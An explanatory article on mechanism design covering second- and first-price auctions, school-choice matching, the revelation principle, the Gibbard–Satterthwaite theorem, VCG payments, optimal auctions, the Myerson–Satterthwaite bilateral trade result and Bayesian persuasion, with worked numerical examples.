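# Mechanism design: how private information shapes outcomes and how far rules can be manipulated

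## What is mechanism design, and what does it assume?

Mechanism design is a branch of economics and game theory that studies how to choose rules for people who act in their own interest and know things the rule-maker does not. The rules may govern an auction, a vote, the assignment of pupils to schools or a contract between a firm and its supplier. Game theorists usually take the rules as given and ask how people will play under them. In mechanism design, they instead start from a desired outcome, such as an item going to the buyer who values it most, and look for rules under which self-interested people will produce it.

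Private information makes this hard because the people who hold it can gain by distorting it. *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007), a public account of that year's Nobel prize in economics, gives everyday examples. Sellers claim that their costs are high to raise the price, people who would benefit from a joint project play down the benefit to reduce their contribution, and well-insured workers claim to be sick.

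Leonid Hurwicz defined a mechanism in general terms in 1960, as a game in which participants send messages and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every collection of messages. According to VoxEU (2007), he started with a planner whose decision depends on information spread among many people. William Vickrey, an economist at Columbia University, worked out the first major case in 1961. In *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, he asked how a public agency could find the right price in a market when the information had to come from traders with a reason to misstate it, and then turned to auctions and sealed tenders. In 1972 Hurwicz introduced incentive compatibility, the requirement that participants do best by reporting truthfully. In 1977 Eric Maskin gave the first general answer to when a designer can make every equilibrium of a mechanism a good one. Roger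 Myerson extended the revelation principle, which lets theorists study all mechanisms by studying truthful ones, and applied it to auctions and regulation. Hurwicz, Maskin and Myerson shared the 2007 Nobel prize.

### The parts of the model

A designer chooses the rules and commits to them. The participants, who may be people, firms or AI agents, then act in their own interest under those rules. A participant's type is everything it privately knows that affects its choices. In the simplest auction, a bidder's type is one number, the most it would pay. The designer cannot see anyone's type but knows which types are possible.

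A mechanism consists of a set of permitted messages or actions for each participant and a rule that turns their choices into an outcome and any payments. In the notation of *Introduction to Mechanism Design* (2014), a set of lecture slides, participant $i$ has type $\theta_i$ and sends message $m_i$, and an outcome function $g$ maps all the messages to a result. The participant's payoff $u_i$ depends on that result and on the types. In most auction models, the payoff is the value of what the participant receives minus what it pays.

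In a direct mechanism, the designer just asks each participant to report its type. An auction that asks for sealed bids in answer to "what is this worth to you?" is direct, unlike an open auction with shouted bids. A manipulation is a report or action that differs from the truthful one and gives the participant a better result.

The model also needs an information structure, which describes what each participant knows or believes about the facts and the other participants. The usual choice is a common prior, a single probability distribution over everybody's types that everyone knows. Vickrey compared it to a parlour game in which each player draws a card from a deck whose composition everyone knows, looks only at that card, and then bids.

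The last element is a prediction of how participants will play. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each participant, in which no participant can raise its expected payoff by changing only its own strategy. Some equilibria are much easier to reach than others, as two ways of auctioning a single item show.

### Second-price and first-price auctions

Three bidders value an item at 10, 7 and 4, and each hands in a sealed bid. In a second-price auction the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If all three bid their values, the first bidder wins, pays 7 and gains 3.

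Whether that bidder could do better with another bid depends on the highest rival bid, which it does not know. The table shows its gain from a low, a truthful and a high bid against three possible values of that rival bid.

| Highest rival bid | Bid 6 | Bid 10 (the true value) | Bid 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | wins, pays 4, gains 6 | wins, pays 4, gains 6 | wins, pays 4, gains 6 |
| 7 | loses, gains 0 | wins, pays 7, gains 3 | wins, pays 7, gains 3 |
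| 12 | loses, gains 0 | loses, gains 0 | wins, pays 12, gains −2 |

In every row, the entry in the middle column is at least as good as the others. This holds beyond the example because a bidder's own bid affects whether it wins but not the price it pays if it does. Bidding below its value can change the result only by making the bidder lose an item it could have won at a profit, and bidding above its value can change the result only by making it win at a price that exceeds the value. If the highest rival bid equals the bidder's value, winning and losing are worth the same. The same reasoning applies to the other two bidders. For example, the one with value 7 could win only by bidding above 10, and would then pay 10.

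Charging the third-highest bid, which Vickrey also considered, would not be an improvement, because bidders could then gain by overbidding. In the same example, if the bidder with value 7 bids 11 against truthful bids of 10 and 4, it wins, pays 4 and gains 3.

In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid. A bidder that bids 10 for an item it values at 10 gains nothing even if it wins, so to profit it has to shade its bid, meaning bid below its value. A lower bid increases the profit from winning but makes winning less likely, so how far to shade depends on the rivals.

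Suppose each bidder believes that each rival's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 12. Vickrey showed that with $N$ bidders of this kind the only equilibrium is for each to bid $(N-1)/N$ of its value, which for three bidders means two-thirds. One can check this for the bidder with value 10. If the rivals follow the rule, none of them bids above 8, so a bid $b$ of up to 8 beats any one rival with probability $b/8$ and both with probability $(b/8)^2$. The expected gain is

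$$(10-b)\left(\frac{b}{8}\right)^2.$$

A bid of 5 gives an expected gain of 1.95, and a bid of 8 gives 2.00. The expected gain is highest, about 2.31, where $20b - 3b^2 = 0$, at $b = 20/3$, or about 6.67.

With values of 10, 7 and 4, the bids are then 6.67, 4.67 and 2.67. The same bidder wins as before but pays 6.67 instead of 7. Vickrey proved that when bidders' values come from one uniform distribution, the average price over many draws is the same under both rules. When their values come from different ranges, bidders shade their bids by different amounts, so a first-price auction can give the item to someone who values it less than another bidder does. A first-price auction also makes bidders spend effort guessing what others will do, which is pointless under the second-price rule.

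### Three standards of prediction

A dominant strategy is a best choice whatever the others do. Message $m_i^*$ is dominant for a participant of type $\theta_i$ if

$$u_i\big(g(m_i^*, m_{-i}), \theta_i\big) \ge u_i\big(g(m_i, m_{-i}), \theta_i\big)$$

for every other message $m_i$ and every combination $m_{-i}$ of messages from the rest. When truthful reporting is dominant for everyone, the mechanism is strategy-proof, as the second-price auction is. A bidder there needs to know the rules and its own value, and nothing about its rivals. Finding one's own value may still take work. Narahari (2012), in *Further Topics in Mechanism Design*, separates that burden from the burden of computing a best strategy, and strategy-proofness lifts only the second.

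The two-thirds bid in the first-price auction meets a weaker standard, Bayesian equilibrium, in which each participant's strategy is best on average, given its beliefs about the others' types and assuming the others play their equilibrium strategies. A direct mechanism is Bayesian incentive compatible if truthful reporting meets this standard. Bayesian equilibrium demands a lot of participants. The bidder with value 10 had to know how many rivals it faced, how their values were distributed and how they turned values into bids, and then solve a maximisation problem. Narahari warns that a slight error in the common prior can change the equilibrium greatly.

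Ex post equilibrium lies between the two. Each participant's strategy must be a best reply to the others' strategies for every possible combination of types, so no participant would regret its choice after learning the others' types. The first-price auction fails this test. In Narahari's example, two bidders have values between 0 and 1, and each bids half its value. A bidder with a value of 0.8 therefore bids 0.4. If it learned that its rival's value was 0.6, and so that the rival was bidding 0.3, it would prefer to bid slightly more than 0.3.

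Participants in an ex post equilibrium don't need to know the probabilities of one another's types, but they must trust one another to play as predicted. If each participant's value depends only on its own type, that trust makes no difference to truthful reporting in a direct mechanism. The others' truthful reports could be any possible reports, so a report that is always best against truthful reports is best against all reports, which makes it dominant. Trust matters when one participant's information affects another's value, as when bidders for oil-drilling rights have each run their own geological test.

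Suppose two bidders have test results $s_1$ and $s_2$, the tract is worth $s_1+s_2$ to either of them, and the seller uses a second-price auction. It is an ex post equilibrium for each bidder to bid twice its own result. If the first bidder wins, it pays $2s_2$ and gains $s_1-s_2$, which is positive exactly when its bid is the higher one. But the strategy is not dominant, because a bidder using it can lose money if the rival doesn't. If a bidder with a result of 3 bids 6 and a rival with a result of 1 bids 5 instead of 2, the first bidder pays 5 for a tract worth 4.

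Under the two weaker standards, a mechanism may also have several equilibria. Even a second-price auction does. Suppose three bidders value an item at 10, 7 and 4, and the one who values it at 7 bids 20 while the others bid 0. Nobody can gain by changing their own bid, but the item doesn't go to the bidder who values it most. Predicting the good equilibrium therefore requires assuming that all participants expect it.

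### School matching without payments

A mechanism does not have to involve payments. Many school districts, for example, assign places using families' ranked lists of schools and a priority order at each school. That order may favour siblings, then children who live nearby, with a lottery to break ties.

Under the Boston mechanism, also called immediate acceptance, each school first considers only the students who ranked it first and permanently assigns them seats in priority order. Schools with seats left then consider students who ranked them second, and so on down the lists. *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, 2006) describes a student who would do better by misreporting her preferences. She prefers school C, then A, then B. C has one seat, which goes to someone with higher priority. She has the highest priority at A, but two students who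 ranked A first have already filled its two seats, so she ends up at B. If she had ranked A first, she would have got in. Boston's own school guide advised parents to consider "less popular schools" for a better chance at their first choice.

Deferred acceptance removes the penalty for an ambitious first choice. Gale and Shapley described the procedure in 1962 in *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage*. Each student applies to her first choice, and each school provisionally holds its highest-priority applicants up to capacity and rejects the rest. Rejected students apply to their next choice, and each school again keeps the highest-priority students from among the new applicants and those it was already holding. The process stops when no school rejects anyone. The student in the example now applies truthfully to C, is rejected, then applies to A and displaces a student with lower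 priority.

The mechanism is strategy-proof for students if they can list as many schools as they like. No mechanism that always respects both sides' preferences in this way is strategy-proof for both students and schools, but that did not matter in Boston because the district set the priorities and schools made no choices. The Boston School Committee voted unanimously for deferred acceptance in July 2005. *Best Response Dynamics in the Boston Mechanism* (2024) lists Chinese college admissions and the public schools of Barcelona among the places that still use versions of the older mechanism.

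### What the theory takes for granted

These predictions depend on four assumptions. One is that participants maximise without error. Vickrey thought that a first-price sale would often misallocate the item if bidders were too unsophisticated to find the equilibrium. A strategy-proof rule makes the best choice simpler, but a bidder still has to see that it is best or trust someone who says so.

Another assumption is the common prior, which Bayesian predictions need but strategy-proof mechanisms do not. In *Robust mechanism design*, Bergemann and Morris object that the literature assumes too much common knowledge among the participants and the planner.

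The theory also assumes that each participant acts alone and under one identity. Vickrey's argument for truthful bidding explicitly excludes collusion. If the bidders with values 10 and 7 agree that the lower bidder will stay out, the price falls from 7 to 4 and they can divide the 3 saved, although no single bidder could have gained by misreporting. The definition of strategy-proofness also doesn't cover a participant who enters several times under different names, since it compares only the reports that one participant can make under one name.

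Finally, mechanism design assumes that the designer follows the rules. In the second-price auction, a seller who has seen the bids could add a fake bid of 9.99 and collect that instead of 7. Vickrey proposed that a trustworthy third party receive and certify all the bids before the seller saw them, and that the winner be given proof that the second-highest bid was real. He admitted that this would not stop a corrupt selling agent and the winner from paying the second-highest bidder to keep quiet while they set the price at the third-highest bid. A first-price auction is easier to police on this point because the winner pays its own bid.

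## What can rules achieve when participants hold private information?

A designer could sell an item by sealed bids, shouted bids, several rounds of offers or many other procedures. The revelation principle lets the designer find the best one, or prove that none reaches some goal, without examining them all. For any equilibrium of any mechanism, there is a direct mechanism in which truthful reporting is an equilibrium and every combination of types leads to the same outcome and payments as in the original equilibrium. Hammond (1989), in *A Revelation Principle for (Boundedly) Bayesian Rationalizable Strategies*, says that he and several other economists discovered the principle more or less independently during the 1970s.

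### The revelation principle

The proof is short. Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, gives it for auctions, but the argument is general.

1. Take any mechanism with outcome function $g$, and an equilibrium in which participant $i$ of type $\theta_i$ sends the message $s_i(\theta_i)$.
2. Build a direct mechanism from it. The designer asks for everyone's type, works out the message that each reported type would have sent, and applies the old rule to those messages. The new outcome function is $f(\theta) = g\big(s_1(\theta_1), \dots, s_n(\theta_n)\big)$.
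3. Suppose the others report truthfully and participant $i$ reports $\theta_i'$ instead of $\theta_i$. The designer then enters the message $s_i(\theta_i')$ on its behalf. But the participant could have sent that message itself under the old rules.
4. In the old equilibrium, sending $s_i(\theta_i')$ was no better than sending $s_i(\theta_i)$. So reporting $\theta_i'$ is no better than telling the truth, and truthful reports reproduce the old outcome.

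In a first-price auction with three bidders whose values lie between 0 and 12, each bids two-thirds of its value in equilibrium. In the direct version, the seller asks bidders for their values, gives the item to the one with the highest report and charges two-thirds of that report. A bidder with value 10 has an expected gain of 2.31 if it reports truthfully, but only 1.95 if it reports 7.5, which is equivalent to bidding 5 in the original auction.

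Truthfulness in the direct mechanism is only as robust as the equilibrium of the original mechanism. If the original strategies were dominant, the direct mechanism is strategy-proof. If they formed a Bayesian equilibrium but were not dominant, as in the first-price auction, it is only Bayesian incentive compatible.

The revelation principle is most useful for proving what mechanisms cannot do. If no truthful direct mechanism reaches a goal, then no mechanism has an equilibrium that reaches it. The principle is less useful for designing mechanisms, because it concerns only one equilibrium, and the direct mechanism may have others. Hammond complains that people often mistake it for a sufficient condition, when it is only a necessary one.

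An auction that Myerson constructed shows how bad the other equilibrium can be. Two bidders each value an item at 10 or 100, and the seller has no use for it. Both values are 10 with probability 1/3, both are 100 with probability 1/3, and they differ the rest of the time. The rules are as follows:

- If both report 100, one of them, chosen at random, buys the item for 100.
- If only one reports 100, that bidder buys the item for 100, and the other pays 30 and gets nothing.
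- If both report 10, the seller gives one of them 15 in cash and the other the item plus 5 in cash, again at random.

Honest reporting is an equilibrium. A bidder with value 100 makes no profit by reporting truthfully. If it reports 10 against an honest rival, it loses 30 with probability 2/3 and gains 60 on average with probability 1/3, so its expected profit is still zero. The seller earns 70 on average, the entire expected value of the item. But another equilibrium is for both bidders to report 10 whatever their values. A bidder with value 100 then expects to gain 60, and the seller gives away the item and 20 in cash every time. Myerson added that different payments can remove this second equilibrium in his example. But in general, a designer has to check for bad equilibria separately, which was the problem Maskin took up in 1977.

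The proof also assumes that the designer will apply $f$ to the reports as promised. In the ordinary first-price auction, the winner's own bid caps the price, but in the direct version a seller who hears a report of 10 could demand 9.99 instead of 6.67. Bidders who foresee this won't report truthfully, so the two mechanisms are equivalent only if the seller follows the rules. According to Conitzer and Walsh's *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, critics also object that the principle assumes participants have unlimited computing power.

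### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Voting is the classic case in which the truthful mechanisms are nearly worthless. Allan Gibbard, a philosopher, and Mark Satterthwaite, an economist, proved this independently in 1973 and 1975. Their theorem concerns rules that let voters rank the alternatives in any order and then select a single winner from those rankings without using chance. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, states that every such rule has at least one of three properties.

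- Some voter can manipulate it in some situation.
- It is dictatorial, meaning that one particular voter always gets their favourite among the possible outcomes.
- It has no more than two possible outcomes.

Arrow's better-known impossibility theorem is about rules that turn voters' rankings into a complete collective ranking. Demuynck (2026) points out in *Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem* that a community often needs only a single choice. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that much of the difficulty Arrow found remains even when a rule has to make only that choice.

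Under the Borda count with four candidates, each ballot gives 3 points to the first-place candidate, 2 to the second, 1 to the third and none to the last. Suppose there are three voters. Voter 1 ranks the candidates A, B, C, D, and voter 2 ranks them C, A, B, D. Voter 3's true ranking is B, A, C, D, but voter 3 considers submitting B, D, C, A.

| Candidate | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3, truthful | Total | Voter 3, altered | New total |
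|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 2 | **7** | 0 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 3 | **6** |
| C | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

A wins if everyone votes truthfully. Voter 3 can get B elected instead by moving A to the bottom of their ballot and putting D, everyone's last choice, second.

Part of the reason the problem is so general is easy to prove. Suppose $x$ wins under a strategy-proof rule, and one voter then changes their ballot without moving anything above $x$. Then $x$ must still win. Suppose $y$ won instead. A voter whose true ranking was the old ballot must prefer $x$ to $y$, or they would gain by submitting the new one. Since nothing moved above $x$, the new ballot also ranks $x$ above $y$. But then a voter whose true ranking was the new ballot would gain by submitting the old one, which contradicts the assumption that the rule is strategy-proof.

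The Borda count fails this test because B wins with voter 3's altered ballot and loses with the truthful one, although voter 3 ranks B first on both. The harder part of the proof shows that when three or more candidates can win, only dictatorial rules pass the test for every possible set of ballots.

A more elaborate ballot would not help, because of the revelation principle. If a voting procedure gave every voter a dominant strategy, the organisers could ask for rankings and play those strategies on the voters' behalf. That would be a strategy-proof rule of the kind the theorem covers. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, derived the theorem from a more general one about games.

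Whether this matters in practice is debatable. Under plurality voting, supporters of a hopeless third candidate often vote for one of the two leading candidates, and the winner may be the one a runoff would have chosen anyway. Conitzer and Walsh reply that the third candidate may be widely liked and lose only because voters expect others not to support that candidate. They add that manipulation favours well-informed voters, wastes effort and hides how popular the losing candidates were. The theorem does not establish how often voters can manipulate or how much they could gain.

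Designers can escape the theorem by giving up one of its premises, for example by restricting preferences. Suppose three residents are choosing a tax rate, their favourite rates are 2, 3 and 6 per cent, and each prefers rates closer to their favourite. Such preferences are called single-peaked. If the rule selects the median favourite, 3 per cent wins. The resident who wants 6 can report 9 without changing the result, and could change it only by reporting less than 3, which would move it further from 6. The median rate also beats any other in a head-to-head majority vote. Dasgupta and Maskin show that majority rule is the only voting rule that combines strategy-proofness with five other conditions, including equal treatment of voters and of alternatives. With unrestricted preferences, however, majority comparisons can form a cycle and leave no winner. Designers also cannot make preferences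 single-peaked by rejecting ballots that don't fit the pattern, because, as Conitzer and Walsh note, this just forces some voters to misreport.

Rules can also use chance. Drawing one ballot at random and electing its first choice is strategy-proof, since a voter whose ballot is drawn wants their true favourite on it. Drawing two candidates at random and holding a majority vote between them is also strategy-proof. Gibbard's 1977 paper shows that, when voters submit rankings without ties, every strategy-proof rule that uses chance is a lottery over rules in which either only one voter's ballot counts or only two candidates can win. If there are at least three candidates and the rule must never elect one whom everybody ranks below some other candidate, the only strategy-proof option is to choose a dictator at random.

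Random dictatorship can miss a compromise that every voter would prefer to the lottery. Suppose two voters have different favourites, each worth 1 to its supporter and 0 to the other voter, while a compromise is worth 0.9 to both. Random dictatorship always selects one of the favourites, so each voter gets 0.5 on average instead of 0.9.

### Payments that make truth optimal

A ranking shows which outcomes a voter prefers, but not by how much. If people can pay, and can value each outcome in money, the designer can use the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which charges each person for the effect of their report on everyone else.

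Each participant $i$ reports a value $\hat v_i(x)$ for every possible outcome $x$. The designer chooses the outcome $x^*$ with the highest total reported value and charges participant $i$

$$p_i = \max_x \sum_{j\neq i}\hat v_j(x) \;-\; \sum_{j\neq i}\hat v_j(x^*).$$

The first term is the most the others could get without $i$, and the second is what they get at the chosen outcome. The payment is therefore the harm that $i$'s presence does to them. In an auction for one item, a losing bidder does no harm and pays nothing. The winner deprives the second-highest bidder of the item and pays that bidder's value, so VCG reduces to the second-price auction.

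Suppose three neighbours must decide whether to turn a vacant lot into a playground or a garden, or leave it empty.

| Neighbour | Playground | Garden | Empty | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 20 | 0 | 15 |
| Cal | 0 | 15 | 0 | 10 |

The garden wins by 35 to 30. Without Ben, the playground would have won and given the others 30, whereas the garden gives them 15, so Ben pays the difference of 15. Without Cal, the playground would also have won and given the others 30, whereas the garden gives them 20, so Cal pays 10. Ana pays nothing because the garden would have won without her too.

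To see why truth is optimal, subtract the payment from $i$'s true value for the chosen outcome. Participant $i$'s payoff is

$$v_i(x^*) + \sum_{j\neq i}\hat v_j(x^*) \;-\; \max_x \sum_{j\neq i}\hat v_j(x).$$

Participant $i$ cannot affect the last term, which depends only on the others' reports, and can affect the first two only through the choice of $x^*$. The first two terms add up to $i$'s true value plus the others' reported values, which is the sum the designer maximises if $i$ reports truthfully. No other report can therefore give $i$ a better outcome, whether or not the others report truthfully. For example, if Ben reports 14, he gets the playground and loses his gain of 5. If he reports 50, he still gets the garden and still pays 15.

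As in the second-price auction, participants can still gain by colluding: if Ben and Cal each report 40, both pay nothing.

The neighbours pay 25 in total, but they cannot simply share it out, because that would give them a reason to misreport. If Ana expected some of the money, she could report 34 for the playground. The playground would still lose, but Ben's payment would rise to 19 and Cal's to 14. In other settings, VCG requires the designer to put money in, which is decisive when a buyer and a seller bargain.

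### What private information costs a seller

VCG gives the item to the bidder who values it most, but a seller may care more about revenue. Myerson asked which auction earns the most on average when the seller knows only the distribution of the bidders' values. The revelation principle allowed him to search only among truthful direct mechanisms.

Suppose there are two bidders whose values are independent and uniform on $[0,1]$, and the item is worth nothing to the seller. Let $Q(v)$ be the probability that a bidder who reports $v$ wins, and $U(v)$ its expected gain from truthful reporting. A bidder with value $v$ that reports $s$ wins as often and pays as much as a bidder whose value really is $s$, but each win is worth $v-s$ more to it. Truth is therefore optimal only if

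$$U(v) \ge U(s) + (v-s)\,Q(s)$$

for all $v$ and $s$. Applying this to two values very close together, in both directions, shows that $U$ must rise at the rate $Q(v)$. Hence

$$U(v) = U(0) + \int_0^v Q(t)\,dt.$$

This gain is the bidder's information rent, the surplus it keeps because the seller cannot see its value. The seller can set $U(0)$ to zero but cannot take the rest. In a second-price auction, a bidder with value $v$ wins with probability $v$, so its rent is $v^2/2$, or 0.32 for a value of 0.8. The average rent is 1/6 per bidder and the higher of the two values averages 2/3, so the seller's expected revenue is $2/3 - 2/6 = 1/3$.

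The rent formula depends only on who wins and on the gain of a bidder with the lowest value, not on payments. Any two auctions with the same winners and the same gain for that bidder must therefore give the seller the same average revenue. This result, Myerson's revenue-equivalence theorem, explains Vickrey's finding that first-price and second-price auctions earn the same on average. To earn more, the seller has to change who gets the item.

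The virtual value shows how. Suppose the seller makes a bidder with value $t$ slightly more likely to win. It can collect up to $t$ for each additional win, but by the rent formula it must leave more rent to that bidder at every value above $t$, and the probability of such a value is $1-t$. The net contribution to revenue is $t-(1-t) = 2t-1$. Expected revenue from a bidder is therefore

$$\int_0^1 (2v-1)\,Q(v)\,dv,$$

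and $2v-1$ is the bidder's virtual value. For a general distribution $F$ with density $f$, it is $v - \frac{1-F(v)}{f(v)}$.

*The Simple Economics of Optimal Auctions* (Bulow and Roberts, 1989) shows that an auctioneer's problem is virtually the same as that of a monopolist who charges different groups different prices. Suppose there is one buyer, whose value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A price of $v$ leads to a sale with probability $q = 1-v$ and earns $q(1-q)$ on average. The marginal revenue from raising the probability of sale is $1-2q$, or $2v-1$. A monopolist stops selling when marginal revenue falls below cost, and the auctioneer should do the same.

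A bidder's virtual value is negative when its value is below 1/2. Selling to such a bidder brings in less than it costs in rent to higher types, so the seller should keep the item if both values are below 1/2 and otherwise sell to the higher bidder. A second-price auction with a reserve price of 1/2 does this. The winner pays the second bid or 1/2, whichever is greater, and truthful bidding is still a dominant strategy.

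| Bidders' values | Probability | Average revenue, no reserve | Average revenue, reserve 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both below 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0 |
| One below, one above | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Both above 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| All cases | 1 | 1/3 | 5/12 |

The reserve price prevents a sale when both values are low, but doubles the average price when only one is high. The seller gains 1/12 on average. The bidders lose twice as much, because their combined rent falls from 1/3 to 1/6. The remaining 1/12 of their loss is wasted, because the item sometimes stays with a seller who has no use for it.

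Here too, the seller must be able to commit, in this case to the reserve price. After a failed auction, the seller still has an item that they don't value but that one of the bidders would buy for less than 1/2. If bidders expect a second, cheaper sale, some with values above 1/2 will wait for it, and the reserve price no longer works as calculated.

When bidders' values are drawn from different distributions, the optimal auction may not sell to the bidder with the highest value. Suppose one bidder's value is uniform on $[0,1]$ and another's is uniform on $[0,2]$, so their virtual values are $2v-1$ and $2v-2$. If the first bidder's value is 0.9 and the second's is 1.3, their virtual values are 0.8 and 0.6, and the first bidder wins. Myerson explains that this handicap discourages the stronger bidder from understating a high value.

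These rules require that a bidder's virtual value rise with its value. Myerson has a more complicated solution for distributions where it doesn't. The seller also needs a reasonable estimate of the distribution. A mistaken estimate leads to the wrong reserve price and lower revenue, though bidders with private values of this kind still have no reason to lie. The assumption that bidders' values are independent matters more. In Myerson's example with two bidders whose values are 10 or 100, each bidder's value was evidence about the other's, and the seller used side bets with each bidder on the other's report to take the whole surplus, leaving the bidders no rent.

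### Trade between one buyer and one seller

In the auction, waste arose because the seller wanted more revenue. When both sides of a trade have private information, some waste is unavoidable even if the designer only wants to maximise their joint gains.

Suppose a seller values an item it owns at $c$, a buyer values it at $v$, and each knows only its own value. Efficiency requires a trade exactly when $v > c$. VCG achieves this by charging the buyer $c$ and paying the seller $v$, so someone else must supply the difference $v-c$, which equals the entire gain from the trade.

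Vickrey had already shown that no trading mechanism could make truthfulness a dominant strategy, be efficient, and run without outside subsidy. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet later found that a mechanism could be efficient and run without subsidy if it only had to be Bayesian incentive compatible, but some participants in their mechanisms could expect to lose by taking part. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) asked what happens if participants may refuse to take part.

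Their theorem assumes that both traders are risk neutral, that $c$ and $v$ are independent, that each has a positive density throughout an interval, and that the interiors of the two intervals overlap. Under these conditions, no mechanism without an outside subsidy can be Bayesian incentive compatible, give every type of buyer and seller a non-negative expected gain, and always produce a trade when $v > c$ and none when $v < c$. By the revelation principle, it follows that no bargaining procedure that either side is free to leave has an efficient equilibrium.

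The proof for values uniform on $[0,1]$ uses information rents again. Let $p(c,v)$ be the probability of trade. As in the auction, the buyer's rent takes $1-v$ out of each trade on average. The seller can overstate its cost, and by the same argument its rent takes $c$. The gain from trade, $v-c$, has to cover both, so a mechanism is feasible only if

$$E\big[p(c,v)\,\big((v-c)-(1-v)-c\big)\big] = 2\,E\big[p(c,v)\,\big(v-c-\tfrac12\big)\big] \ge 0.$$

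In other words, the average gap between value and cost among the trades that take place must be at least 1/2. If every efficient trade took place, the average gap would be only 1/3. The expression above would then equal $-1/6$, so an outsider would have to contribute at least 1/6 on average. VCG requires exactly this average contribution. It equals the whole expected gain from efficient trade, since half of all pairs should trade, with an average gain of 1/3.

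Without a subsidy, the designer must give up some trades, and the best ones to give up are those with the smallest gains. More formally, maximising expected gains subject to the feasibility condition means adding a multiple $\lambda$ of the condition to the objective and allowing a trade whenever

$$(v-c) + 2\lambda\big(v-c-\tfrac12\big) \ge 0.$$

This depends only on the gap $v-c$, so the best rule allows a trade when the gap is at least some number $k$. For pairs that meet this test, the average gap is $k + (1-k)/3 = (1+2k)/3$. Setting it equal to 1/2 gives $k = 1/4$. The probability of a trade is then $(1-k)^2/2 = 9/32$, and the expected gain is

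$$\frac{9}{32}\times\frac12 = \frac{9}{64} \approx 0.141,$$

compared with $1/6 \approx 0.167$ if every worthwhile trade took place. Private information destroys about 16 per cent of the possible gains, even under the best rules.

A simple procedure reaches this limit. The buyer and seller simultaneously name prices, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson had found an equilibrium in which a seller with cost $c$ asks for $\frac23c+\frac14$ and a buyer with value $v$ offers $\frac23v+\frac1{12}$. Each shades its price to get better terms, so they trade if and only if $v-c$ exceeds 1/4. With a cost of 0.3 and a value of 0.7, the seller asks for 0.45, the buyer offers 0.55 and they trade at 0.50. With a cost of 0.4 and a value of 0.6, the seller asks for about 0.52 and the buyer offers about 0.48, so they don't trade, even though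 trading would produce a gain of 0.2.

A profit-seeking broker reduces the gains from trade further. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that a broker who controls all trade between the buyer and seller would allow it only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/2. The expected gain falls to 1/12, half of what is possible, and the broker keeps half of that 1/12.

Efficient trade can be possible when the theorem's assumptions don't hold. If the buyer's lowest possible value exceeded the seller's highest possible cost, any fixed price in between would be efficient. Gaps in the distributions of values and costs can also make efficient trade possible. In an example from Myerson and Satterthwaite, the seller's cost is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is either 0 or 3, so a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. With many buyers and sellers of ordinary goods, the inefficiency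 shrinks towards zero because no single trader has much influence on the price. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, challenge the assumption that a unit of money is worth the same to a trader whatever happens. Efficient trade becomes possible if traders are sufficiently averse to risk or their wealth affects their valuations strongly enough, and Garratt and Pycia argue that empirically plausible levels of risk aversion can be enough.

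## How does a change in who knows what change the outcome?

An auctioneer who cannot change the rules may still be able to decide whether bidders inspect the goods. A website can decide which customer data a shop sees before setting its prices. Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium*, call someone in this position an information designer, who chooses what participants learn but cannot control the mechanism or anyone's actions. Holding the rules fixed and varying the information shows how much of an outcome depends on who knows what. The simplest case has one person who supplies information and one who acts on it.

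### Persuading a judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor and a judge who both believe that a defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge considers a wrongful conviction and a wrongful acquittal equally bad, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to question, but he must by law report the full results.

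Without an investigation, the judge always acquits. With one that reveals the whole truth, she convicts 30 per cent of the time. The prosecutor can get more convictions with an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminated defendant is then guilty with probability 0.5, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so she convicts all 60.

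No investigation can raise the conviction rate above 60 per cent. The judge's belief in guilt after seeing the result must average 0.3, because a rational person cannot expect evidence to move her belief in a particular direction. If she convicts with probability $p$, her belief is at least 0.5 in those cases and at least 0 in the rest, so $0.3 \ge 0.5p$ and $p \le 0.6$. To reach 0.6, the prosecutor must design the investigation so that her belief is exactly 0.5 whenever she convicts and 0 whenever she acquits.

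The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and why, so nobody has deceived her. But she gains nothing from the investigation. If she acquitted everyone without it, she would be right in 70 cases out of 100. With it, she is right in all 40 acquittals and in half of the 60 convictions, which is again 70.

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the averaging condition is the only limit that rational updating imposes. For any collection of beliefs whose average is the prior, some investigation produces them. Let $\hat v(\mu)$ be the sender's expected payoff when the receiver holds belief $\mu$, and let $\mu_0$ be the prior. The sender then chooses beliefs $\mu_k$ and their probabilities $\tau_k$ to solve

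$$\max \sum_k \tau_k\,\hat v(\mu_k) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_k \tau_k\,\mu_k = \mu_0.$$

The best attainable payoff is $V(\mu_0)$, where $V$ is the concave closure of $\hat v$, the smallest concave function that is nowhere below $\hat v$. On a graph, $V$ looks like a string stretched over the top of $\hat v$. The prosecutor's payoff is 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 from there on, so $V$ rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the belief goes from 0 to 0.5. At a belief of 0.3, $V$ is 0.6.

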